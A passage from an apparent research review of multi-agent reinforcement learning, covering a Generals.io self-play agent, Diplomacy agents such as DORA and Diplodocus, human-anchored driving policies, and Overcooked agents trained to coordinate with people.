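About 63% of the weight average comes from the last thousand iterations. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the averaged network was stronger than the latest network at every check, by 65 Elo points on average, though the lead had shrunk to 32 by the end. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and preserves skills against opponents that the current network no longer meets. A pool of past versions also helps preserve such skills. Robinson's theorem about fictitious play doesn't cover weight averaging, because averaging weights isn't the same as averaging strategies.

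The other main change was to train only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions. Many moves come late in games that one side has already effectively won, and the agent learns little from them. Skipping the other three quarters halved the time per iteration.

Training took seven days on four graphics processors. By Straka's count, the second agent trained on 260 billion timesteps, about 1,800 times as many as the first agent's 143 million. A new simulator that runs entirely on graphics processors made the increase possible.

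### Two months on the ladder

The agent played on the public one-on-one ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, with fixed weights. It was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Its results against people were:

| Opponent's rating | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 263 | 67 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 198 | 37 | 84.3% |
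| Below 80 | 306 | 40 | 88.4% |

The Generals.io agent lost about one game in nine even to players rated below 80, while OpenAI Five lost fewer than one in a hundred games against the public. Luck probably explains part of this, because a player who marches into unseen territory may happen upon an undefended general.

Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the period. The agent came first under all six methods they tried, but with varying certainty. An Elo rating that changes slowly gives a 0.3% chance that some other player was at least as good, while one that reflects only about the last ten games gives a 25% chance.

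The results against the two strongest people are more convincing. Up to 20 September, the agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever. It beat shimatetsu 32–18. The result against shimatetsu is less secure, because the score was 25–17 when the two months ended, and an evenly matched agent would do at least that well about one time in seven. The agent then won seven of the eight later games.

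Both players knew they were facing a bot, according to Straka, and its replays were public. Mithraaaa played it more than 250 times, far more than any professional played AlphaStar or ROA-Star under test conditions, and still won only 26% of the games. That gave a very good player plenty of chances to find any weakness he could exploit at will. But these were ordinary ladder games, and he may not have been trying strange strategies.

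Speed is also a less serious objection than it was for AlphaStar, because each player can make only one move every half-second. The agent still had an advantage, since it chose a move in just 32 milliseconds and could respond to every change on the board.

### Losses and the missing attack

The agent's 201 losses don't reveal any particular counter-strategy. No opponent who played it at least ten times in the two months won more than half of those games. KyIe VaIentine came closest, winning 9 of 21, which is consistent with chance.

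Straka and colleagues didn't train an attacker against the agent, so there is no dedicated attack to give a lower bound on how exploitable it is. Results against people don't give one either, because nobody who played it many times came out ahead. An attack would be fairly easy to try, as the researchers have released their training code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million turns a second on one processor. Until someone tries, the evidence for this agent is much like the evidence for KataGo before 2022: years of training games, excellent results against people and no known flaw.

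Straka writes that his agent has already dropped from first to second on the ladder. He adds that other people have built on the released code and that some of their agents are arguably better.

One part of the Generals.io agent's network focuses most on the area where the enemy general is likely to be. After the players had met but before the general came into view, it focused on the correct 3×3 block of cells 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Because the agent was playing against itself in these games, these results don't show how well the agent would locate the general of a person who expands in unfamiliar ways.

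### The case against the outer loop

Straka and colleagues divide training into two loops. The inner loop improves one policy by reinforcement learning, and the outer loop selects the opponents that policy trains against. PSRO and AlphaStar's league differ mainly in the outer loop, which does nothing in self-play. The researchers ask whether large projects need the outer loop if the inner one is good enough.

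Their argument also rests on a comparison by Max Rudolph and colleagues, covering more than 7,000 training runs on standard test games with hidden information. Carefully tuned policy gradients with a simple penalty or bonus did as well as or better than the specialised methods, including PSRO, neural versions of fictitious play, and methods based on counterfactual regret minimization, a technique that poker programs use to shift towards actions that would have worked better. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that methods rooted in game theory would clearly win.

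This comparison has an important advantage over ladder results because Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability, which was possible only because the games were small. All of the games were also two-player and zero-sum. The result is evidence against using PSRO by default in such games. It is less relevant to AlphaStar's league, whose exploiters look for attacks that the main agent would never meet in self-play. In a small game, an agent that plays somewhat randomly will eventually try nearly everything, so it has less need of exploiters.

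A league relies on past versions to prevent circling, and the successful agents used other forms of damping for this. DeepNash and Ataraxos penalize large departures from a reference, while the Generals.io agent uses a bonus for unpredictability, limits on the size of each update and averaged weights. Straka argues that his method is practically the same as magnetic mirror descent, which provably converges in games of this type. The resemblance is a good reason to expect his method to work, but the proof doesn't cover a neural network trained with these approximations. The evidence therefore favours self-play with some form of damping over self-play without it.

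### How far this carries over to StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a much larger game than Generals.io. A Generals.io agent chooses among at most 4,761 combinations of cell and move, many of them illegal at any given moment, compared with 10^26 for AlphaStar.

The difference in exploration probably matters more. Generals.io has one kind of unit, and the only long-term investment is capturing a castle. Moving the generals closer together was enough to give a random player some wins, and everything the agent learned on those maps was still useful when the generals were farther apart. Putting two StarCraft bases side by side would also produce early wins, but mostly for quick attacks with basic units. It wouldn't teach an agent to build the series of structures needed for aircraft. Even in Generals.io, Straka's first agent got stuck on all-out attack when it had little training, and StarCraft has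 many more strategies that an agent can get stuck on in this way.

The AlphaStar agent that did so badly without human data trained for only 10 billion steps, while the second Generals.io agent trained for 260 billion in a far simpler game. The Generals.io results suggest that the AlphaStar agent might have done well with more training. The benefit of hand-designed rewards in Generals.io also shrank, from 150 Elo points after one day to about 90 after two. But nobody has shown that the same would happen in StarCraft, where each step takes much more compute to simulate.

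No one has directly tested the effect of a league in Generals.io either. Straka and colleagues varied the averaging, move selection, reward and training schedules, but they never added past versions or exploiters as opponents for the same agent with the same amount of computation. Comparing the first and second agents doesn't isolate the effect of a league, because they also differed in network design and had vastly different amounts of practice. The second agent shows that a league isn't necessary to beat the best people at this game. A league might still produce a stronger agent, or one that is just as strong but harder to exploit.

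The case for dropping leagues is therefore good for two-player zero-sum games where simulation takes little compute and an agent can reach wins through random play or a simple series of easier versions of the game. It is weaker where good strategies depend on long sequences of actions that an agent is unlikely to find by chance. Those strategies have to come from another source, such as the human replays that helped train AlphaStar.

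## Diplomacy: when self-play finds a way of playing that people do not share

The Stratego and Generals.io agents beat top players without training on human games, but both games have two players with opposed interests, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. Diplomacy has seven players, and a player who gets no help from rivals rarely does well. Researchers at Meta trained one Diplomacy agent without human data and several with it, then tested both kinds in games against people.

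### Support without messages

Each player commands the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War. The map has 75 locations, including 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Every turn, the players secretly write orders for all their units, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including a rival's. Players normally negotiate between turns. In the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages, so they can show their intentions only through their orders.

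If nobody wins outright, a player with C centres scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59%, 33% and 8%. Seven equally good players would average 1/7 each, or 14.3%.

An attack succeeds only if it has more support than the defence, so two neighbours often need to combine against a third. Suppose North and South each have one army next to a province that a single enemy army holds.

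| | South attacks | South supports North |
|---|---|---|
| North attacks | Fails | Succeeds |
| North supports South | Succeeds | Fails |

In one population of players, the northern neighbour always attacks and the southern one supports. In another, the roles are reversed. Both populations are at equilibrium, because no member can gain by switching alone. But if a player from the second population joins the first, the attack fails every time. When the newcomer plays North, it supports an attack that South never makes. When it plays South, both armies attack without support.

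This is the problem of the two drivers on the narrow road, but here a newcomer who can't cooperate also falls behind the other players, who keep cooperating with one another.

### DORA: learning the game from nothing

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, describe DORA, which learned entirely from self-play, with no human games and no shaped rewards. It has a value network, which estimates each player's final score from a given position, and a proposal network, which suggests orders worth considering. On each turn of a training game, DORA does the following:

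1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 complete sets of orders for each player.
2. The value network estimates the result of different combinations, looking one turn ahead.
3. An algorithm called regret matching repeatedly shifts probability towards orders that would have done better, which gives an approximate equilibrium σ for this turn.
4. The program looks for orders that the proposal network missed. It takes a good set of orders, picks a place on the map and randomly changes the orders of nearby units. If the best variant improves the result enough, it joins the candidates and the program recalculates σ.
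5. The players usually choose their orders from σ, with some random exploration.

Training moves the value of position s towards

r + γ Σ σ(a) V(s′),

where r is any reward, γ is the discount factor, a is a combination of everyone's orders and s′ is the position it leads to. The proposal network learns to suggest the orders that σ uses.

Step 4 is a version of the double oracle method from which PSRO developed. Diplomacy needs it because a player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders per turn, and very few of them may be good. In one game against a person, only two of the opponent's more than four million possible sets of orders could force back DORA's advanced army. An earlier version of the agent had considered neither, but human players quickly saw them.

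### Two players: better than the experts, and still exploitable

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, could practise against the agent as much as they liked before their official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after the researchers corrected for luck in the agent's random choices.

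The researchers then trained exploiters against the finished DORA agent. The best one started from DORA's own networks and won 90.5% of its games. Letting DORA search for extra orders during play reduced this only to 85.8%. Like KataGo, DORA could beat experts and still lose heavily to a program trained to beat it. But at least in this variant, DORA learned to outplay people without human data.

### Seven players: one newcomer among six

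For the full game, the researchers seated one agent with six copies of another. DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. The "human-start" agent learned by self-play much as DORA did, but started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human policy to propose orders during training.

| One agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
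|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

These agents' scores depend on which other agents are in the game. DORA and SearchBot each score below 14.3% among copies of the other, and so do DORA and the human-start agent. If one agent in a pair were simply better, it should score above 14.3% among copies of the weaker one, as the human-start agent does among copies of SearchBot.

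The clearest evidence comes from a second DORA, which the researchers trained in the same way with a different random seed. One run scored 7.5% when it played against six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% against six copies of the first. Neither run had learned from people, so a clash between human and machine habits can't explain these scores. The most likely explanation is that the game has many incompatible equilibria and that the one self-play reaches depends partly on chance.

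DORA may also have been a weaker player in the full game. The researchers took an agent trained from scratch without step 4 and trained it further with that step. Its score among six SearchBots rose from 3.5% to 8.0%, so better exploration helped even against agents with human habits. Some of DORA's remaining deficit could come from orders it had never discovered.

Starting from human play helped, but further self-play reduced the benefit. The agent that started from human play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. A version that also updated the policy proposing its training moves scored only 18.6% after 300,000. Developers could easily have missed the decline if they had tested each agent only against copies of itself.

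### A penalty for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, dealt with this drift by adding a penalty to the search. Their method, piKL, has each player i maximize

u(π, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(π ‖ τ),

where u is the expected score when player i follows policy π and the others follow π₋ᵢ. The anchor policy τ comes from imitating human games, and D is again the KL divergence. AlphaStar's training had a similar penalty, but piKL uses it to make the search predict people better.

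The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, the player only maximizes its score, and with a very large λ it just imitates people. In between, if the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy has the same form as in DeepNash's training, with each action's probability proportional to

τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose people in some position attack 10% of the time and otherwise hold, and the search finds that attacking is worth 0.05 more. The probability of attacking then depends on λ as follows:

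| λ | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |

In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that search with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, the search scored higher and predicted human orders better than it did without a penalty. By contrast, DORA's most probable order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time.

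### Diplodocus: expecting human play without copying it

piKL applied the penalty only to search during play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, put it into self-play training as well. They kept most of DORA's training method, but replaced regret matching with a version of piKL that draws λ at random from several values. The resulting agent is called Diplodocus.

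Drawing λ at random gives the agent a varied set of imagined opponents. Those with a high λ play much like the people in the records, while those with a low λ choose stronger moves. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, so the penalty on its own moves is tiny. In the example above, it would almost certainly attack even if people did so only one time in a million. The human data therefore mostly affects what Diplodocus expects the other players to do.

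The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with lower and higher values of λ. They also trained BRBot, an approximate best response to the imitation policy alone.

### Two hundred games with people

The four agents played a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games, always against six people. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion.

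They had also tested the agents in a pool of eight artificial agents, all built on human data.

| Agent | Average score in the artificial pool | Average score among people | Elo rank out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranking covers the four agents and the 39 people who played at least five games. The agents' scores in games with people have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or clearly separate it from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is about three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

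The four agents in this tournament averaged about 22%, which leaves an average of 13% for each human seat. DORA, which was trained without any human games, also scored 13%. That is a mediocre result, far from its dominance in the two-player variant.

Results in the artificial pool predicted results against people well here, probably because every agent in the pool had learned from people. Tests against copies of DORA would have been badly misleading. Even the human-start agent scored only 3.2% against them, though it scored 20% in the artificial pool after retraining, well ahead of DORA.

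Three expert players also reviewed games from each agent without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak.

The experts agreed about DORA. It attacked too many players at once, and in one game as France it attacked Italy, its only ally. One expert thought it failed to allow for "vindictiveness". In a game as Turkey, it seemed to keep expecting Russia not to attack. These mistakes make sense if DORA's partners in self-play always made the best move for themselves from the current position, because such partners don't hold grudges. But another expert noticed avoidable blunders even when DORA was working alone, which suggests it was also a weaker player.

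### Surprising people who have conventions

Diplodocus learned from human data but wasn't restricted to human strategies. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a later Meta agent, recalls that Diplodocus played Germany as a naval power, which left its western border weak. The strategy worked because of how people usually interpret the board: most French players thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat to them, so they didn't attack.

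In another game, Diplodocus moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units where this had no tactical use, which he took as an offer to cooperate. When he accepted and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. An agent that had never learned how people signal friendship would have had trouble gaining his trust.

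Zijlstra helped to develop Cicero, an agent that plays the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. After ignoring an ally's message, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen it in time, probably because people in its training data did the same. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used the excuse repeatedly on the same player. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play from scratch would almost certainly not even produce English.

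### Newer evidence from driving

Recent Diplomacy work still uses human data. *DipLLM* (2025), for example, plays the no-press game with a fine-tuned language model, which first learned from vast amounts of human writing.

A closer test comes from simulated driving, where up to 32 road users share a scene. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play, rewarding them only for reaching a destination and penalizing them for colliding or leaving the road. They also gave some policies a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitated human drivers. They then had each policy drive one car among recorded human traffic.

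| Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

Training with half an hour of driving records cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but barely changed the share of successful trips, because the cars left the road more often. The unanchored policy drove fast and swerved around the recorded cars. Its collisions were also worse, with 23% of them changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for a policy trained with the penalty.

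These policies drove among recorded traffic, which can't react by braking or giving way, so the test shows how well a policy fits in with human traffic but not how people would respond to it. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real roads.

### Would a broader population have included human conventions?

DORA trained only against itself, so its results don't rule out that an agent could learn human conventions from a larger artificial population. The two runs settled on different ways of playing, which gives some reason to hope that it could. A hundred runs would probably produce many more ways of playing, and an agent trained with all of them would have to become more flexible.

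The difficulty is the number of possible conventions. Suppose Diplomacy involved 20 independent choices like the one between North and South, each with two workable answers. That would give about a million combinations, and a hundred runs that settled each choice at random would almost certainly miss the combination people use. The best of the hundred would probably still match people on 15 or more of the 20 choices. How much that would help depends on how much harm the remaining mismatches do.

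Adding exploiters wouldn't necessarily bring the population closer to human play, because their training doesn't reward them for acting like plausible human allies. Self-play can produce many strategies that are all good replies to one another but unfamiliar to people.

Even if the population included the human convention, the agent would have to recognise it during play. An agent that met the North and South conventions equally often, and couldn't tell which one its partner followed, would coordinate only half the time. In Diplomacy, players' earlier moves reveal some of their habits, so an agent with a memory might learn to use those habits to recognise the convention.

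Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that methods that learn to cooperate with people without human data had worked in simplified settings, such as the cooking game Overcooked, but hadn't proved competitive with people in large ones. Driving offers a partial counterexample. Cornelisse and colleagues describe GIGAFLOW, an earlier system that learned to drive naturally and cautiously through self-play without human records. Its developers randomized the training conditions, which broadened the agent's experience, but they also tuned nine reward terms by hand. They used what they knew about good driving to choose those rewards, so GIGAFLOW's success doesn't show that variety alone would have been enough.

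## Overcooked: diverse artificial partners as preparation for human partners

Diplomacy may have too many possible conventions for a population of artificial agents to cover. The cooking game Overcooked has far fewer, so researchers use it to test whether an agent trained with many artificial partners can work with a person it has never played with.

### Why a partner's habits cost points

Most studies use the simplified Overcooked game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them.

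The five standard kitchens pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a ring and block each other unless they go in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes while the other has the pots, so neither can make soup alone.

Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why unfamiliar play does more harm in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. In a zero-sum game, an agent chooses a move that earns 3 points against the opponent's best reply. If the opponent replies badly, the agent gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that earns 8 points if its partner does what it expects. If the partner doesn't, they both get 1. Even a skilled and willing cook can cause this problem by going the other way around the ring.

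Agents had already played well alongside people in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues point out that those results may reflect the agents' individual skill more than any ability to coordinate.

### Self-play compared with a model of people

To test this, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split the games in half and trained an imitation network on each half. One network served as a practice partner, and the other stood in for people during testing.

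They then compared three kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained in a population of three agents, and one trained mainly with the practice partner, a model of people. The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves or one another, but with the stand-in for people they struggled even to match the imitation network. The agent trained with the practice partner did much better.

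Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). These figures exclude games in which people did nothing or deliberately got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

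The gap was smaller with people than with the imitation network that stood in for them, probably because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agent always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned to avoid that route, which the imitation network couldn't do.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results, that practising with an erratic imitator might help simply because it exposes the agent to more situations, whether or not the imitator resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, but later studies found that training with varied partners could prepare an agent to play with people, even without data from human games.

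### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed that sets their initial networks.
2. Keep three frozen copies of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned about half its final score, and the finished version. This gives 96 partners.
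3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96. The partners never change, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The resulting agent approximates a best response to the whole set of partners. Partners trained from different random seeds can learn different conventions, and copies saved early in training act as less skilled partners and require no extra training.

Suppose each self-play agent in Coordination Ring is equally likely to settle on either direction. With four agents, the chance that they all choose the same one is one in eight. With 32, it is about one in two billion. A population can easily cover a single choice like this, but not the million combinations in the Diplomacy example.

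Strouse and colleagues tested what each kind of variety contributed. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of held-out partner:

| Partners in training | Model of human play | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three copies, with varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished copies only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
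| Finished copies only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

The weaker copies mattered most. Varying the network design helped only when they were missing.

Removing the weaker copies also shrinks the population from 96 to 32, but size doesn't explain the drop. When trained with eight self-play agents and all their copies, 24 partners in total, FCP delivered 9.1 soups with the human model, compared with 4.7 when trained with 32 finished agents. Increasing the number of self-play agents from 32 to 128 raised the score only from 10.6 to 10.8, which is within the variation between training runs.

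### What people did and preferred

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents and earned ten cents per soup. After every two games, they said which partner they preferred. The average bonus was $6.74, so they delivered about 67 soups each, or a little over three per game.

People delivered significantly more soups with FCP than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population trained together, or an agent trained with a model of human play (p < 0.001 in each case). FCP also did better than a version trained without the weaker copies. People often stood still, which partners rarely do in self-play, so training with unskilled partners may have helped prepare FCP for them.

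Participants also preferred FCP to every alternative, though the preference over the agent trained with the human model was barely significant (p = 0.047). They liked that agent better than the one from the population, even though they delivered about as many soups with each, so the score didn't capture everything people wanted from a partner.

FCP shows that an agent can learn to cooperate with people in this game without training on human games. But Strouse and colleagues trained the competing human model on only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so more human data might have produced a stronger one. They also used a model of human play to choose the size of FCP's population, so human games played a small part in its design.

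### Rewarding partners for being different

FCP relies on random seeds to produce different conventions. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) instead rewards partners for acting differently from one another. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, use a version of this reward:

r = −ln max(π̄(a | o), ε)

Here π̄(a | o) is the average probability that the population gives to action a after observation o, and ε is a small number that keeps the reward finite. Training adds this reward, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the points for cooking.

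Suppose nine out of ten partners always go clockwise around the ring and one always goes anticlockwise. Going clockwise earns a bonus of −ln 0.9, or 0.11, while going anticlockwise earns −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The bonus therefore encourages some partners to switch to anticlockwise. Once the population is evenly split, both directions earn 0.69, so the bonus no longer favors either one.

However, a population of random partners can receive the same bonus as a varied one. Ten partners who each toss a coin to choose a direction produce the same average behaviour as five who always go clockwise and five who always go anticlockwise, but only the second population gives the agent practice with fixed habits.

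Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use a measure that separates the two cases:

D = H(π̄) − average of H(πⱼ),

where πⱼ is the policy of partner j and H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) measures how unpredictable a policy is. For the coin-tossers, D is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. For the partners with fixed habits, it is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69.

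Another approach, CoMeDi, trains a population to follow distinct conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Coordination Ring with four agents, and only CoMeDi's average score was higher than the average with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The FCP agent added onions anyway, producing worthless mixed soups. FCP's partners acted differently from one another, but they had all trained to maximize the same score, so none of them would choose tomatoes out of preference. The paper argues that a population should include partners with such preferences, even when they earn fewer points.

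### When more variety did not help

Zhang and colleagues also varied the kitchens. Their method, CECP, trains partners by self-play in a large range of computer-generated kitchens, then trains an agent with those partners in similar kitchens. The agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, 73 people scored significantly higher with CECP than with any of five alternatives, including FCP, MEP and CoMeDi. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while those three had trained in both. Yet its partners were the least varied of the four populations in these kitchens, by the measure D:

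| Partner population | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.245 | 0.334 |
| FCP | 0.384 | 0.377 |
| MEP | 0.409 | 0.366 |
| CoMeDi | 0.456 | 0.493 |

This shows that the most varied population doesn't necessarily produce the best partner for people. CECP also differed in its kitchens and its prediction task, so partner variety may still be useful.

Varied kitchens can help even without varied partners. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kunal Jha and others found in 2025 that self-play across many kitchens generalised well to human partners, but that adding a population of partners did not work well with standard networks. In a simpler game, where two players had to meet at the same goal, an agent trained by self-play in many environments still developed private conventions, and it scored only about half as much as CECP when both the partner and the goal locations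 were new.

Population training also failed to make agents flexible about their roles. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with scripted partners that did only half the job. When the partner served soup but never fetched onions, the self-play agent should have filled the pots, but it added no onions. FCP and MEP agents also kept to plating and did little when their partner was already doing it. When the partner filled the pots and started them cooking, FCP served 3.0 soups per game, compared with 5.6 for self-play. Few people would refuse to fetch any onions, but some of Strouse and colleagues' participants described partners who chose a role and stuck to it.

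A negative result from another game is less convincing. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) uses a game in which simulated drones chase targets that observers help them find. It compares agents trained with the same teammates throughout to agents trained with a rotating set of teammates that used three different learning algorithms. With an unfamiliar artificial teammate, the rotated agents averaged 174.5 points and the others 129.4, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Rotation also required three times as much training in total.

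LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the extra complexity isn't necessary in this game. But the rotated agents' average was 35% higher, and the standard deviations were 180 and 154 points. If those figures describe the variation between episodes, it would take roughly 200 episodes per method to detect such a difference reliably. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a substantial benefit.

### Whether artificial partners pick the same winners

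In the studies by Carroll, Strouse and Zhang and their colleagues, the method that did best with artificial partners also did best with people. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, give scores for both kinds of partner. They compared their agent, IAD, with an earlier one called HiPT. Each can switch between several learned ways of playing during a game. In the table, HiPT's score comes first and IAD's second:

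| Kitchen | Held-out self-play partners | Model of human play | 24 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 118 / 173 | 93 / 149 | 80 / 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 86 / 141 | 66 / 124 | 136 / 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 / 115 | 78 / 97 | 46 / 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 38 / 60 | 35 / 44 | 40 / 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 36 / 44 | 25 / 35 | 20 / 35 |

IAD won all 15 comparisons. The artificial partners were much less reliable for predicting the scores themselves. In Coordination Ring, both agents scored about half as much with people as with self-play partners, while in Asymmetric Advantages they scored considerably more with people. The model of human play predicted these scores no better, although it was trained on human games.

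Sheng and Paleja's results are less consistent. Their method, IBTS, rewards agents for actions that help their teammates contribute, then trains the final agent to steer a team towards the more successful ways of working. They compared it with MEP and GAMMA. GAMMA uses a generative model to produce more varied partners, and in this study it built on MEP. The artificial partners were language models instructed to act agreeable, extraverted or neurotic.

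| Agent | Language-model partners, overall average | One person, Pipeline kitchen | Two people, Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBTS | 186.9 | 251.4 | 479.1 |
| GAMMA | 158.6 | 173.7 | 423.0 |
| MEP | 133.7 | 217.0 | 435.1 |

IBTS ranked first throughout, but GAMMA and MEP swapped places. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because each human column comes from only ten people or ten pairs, and the language-model average covers three kitchens and both team sizes. Testing with language models also overstated IBTS's advantage. In the two-player Pipeline kitchen, IBTS scored 107% more than MEP with language models but only 16% more with people.

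The choice of which agents to test with people is also biased. Sheng and Paleja tested only their three strongest learned agents with people, which excluded FCP, although it averaged 110.6 with the language models. Ahmad and colleagues also left FCP out of their human study, although it had beaten HiPT in four of five kitchens with self-play partners and in all five with the human model. Strouse and colleagues also used artificial partners to decide which agents to test with people. These studies give fairly good evidence that the agents that do best with artificial partners will also do well with people, but they can't show how often screening with artificial partners excludes an agent that would have worked well with people.

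## Agents that learn to adapt to a new opponent during play

An agent can prepare for unfamiliar players by learning one policy that holds up against everyone, such as choosing each move with equal probability in rock-paper-scissors. It can also learn to work out who it is playing with and adapt. Training with a varied population can produce either kind of agent. For example, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play might learn to recognise each partner's habits, or it might settle on one way of playing that works tolerably with all of them.

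### Training for a series of games

Developers who want an adaptive agent usually train it on series of games. For each series, the training program draws an opponent o from a distribution p and keeps it for K episodes. The agent keeps its memory from one episode to the next, and training looks for the weights θ that maximize

E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K],

where R_k is the agent's score in episode k and the average covers all the opponents that p can produce. The sum matters because learning about an opponent often costs points early on and earns them back later.

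Suppose an agent and a partner play 20 rounds together, and the partner's habit earns the team 4 points a round. Some partners would switch to a better habit, worth 8 points a round, if the agent tried it for three rounds. The team would score nothing in those three rounds. Trying the better habit earns 17 × 8 = 136 points with a partner who switches and 17 × 4 = 68 with one who doesn't, compared with 80 for keeping the old habit. It is worth trying if more than about 18% of partners would switch. With only four rounds left, it is never worth trying, so an agent trained on very short series would learn not to experiment.

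### Changing the weights or remembering

In the gradient-based form, the agent goes on learning during the series. After some games against a new opponent, it changes its weights from θ to

θ′ = θ + α∇R(θ),

where ∇R(θ) is the direction in which its average score against this opponent rises fastest and α is the size of the step. Training happens in advance and looks for a starting point θ from which one or a few such steps help as much as possible.

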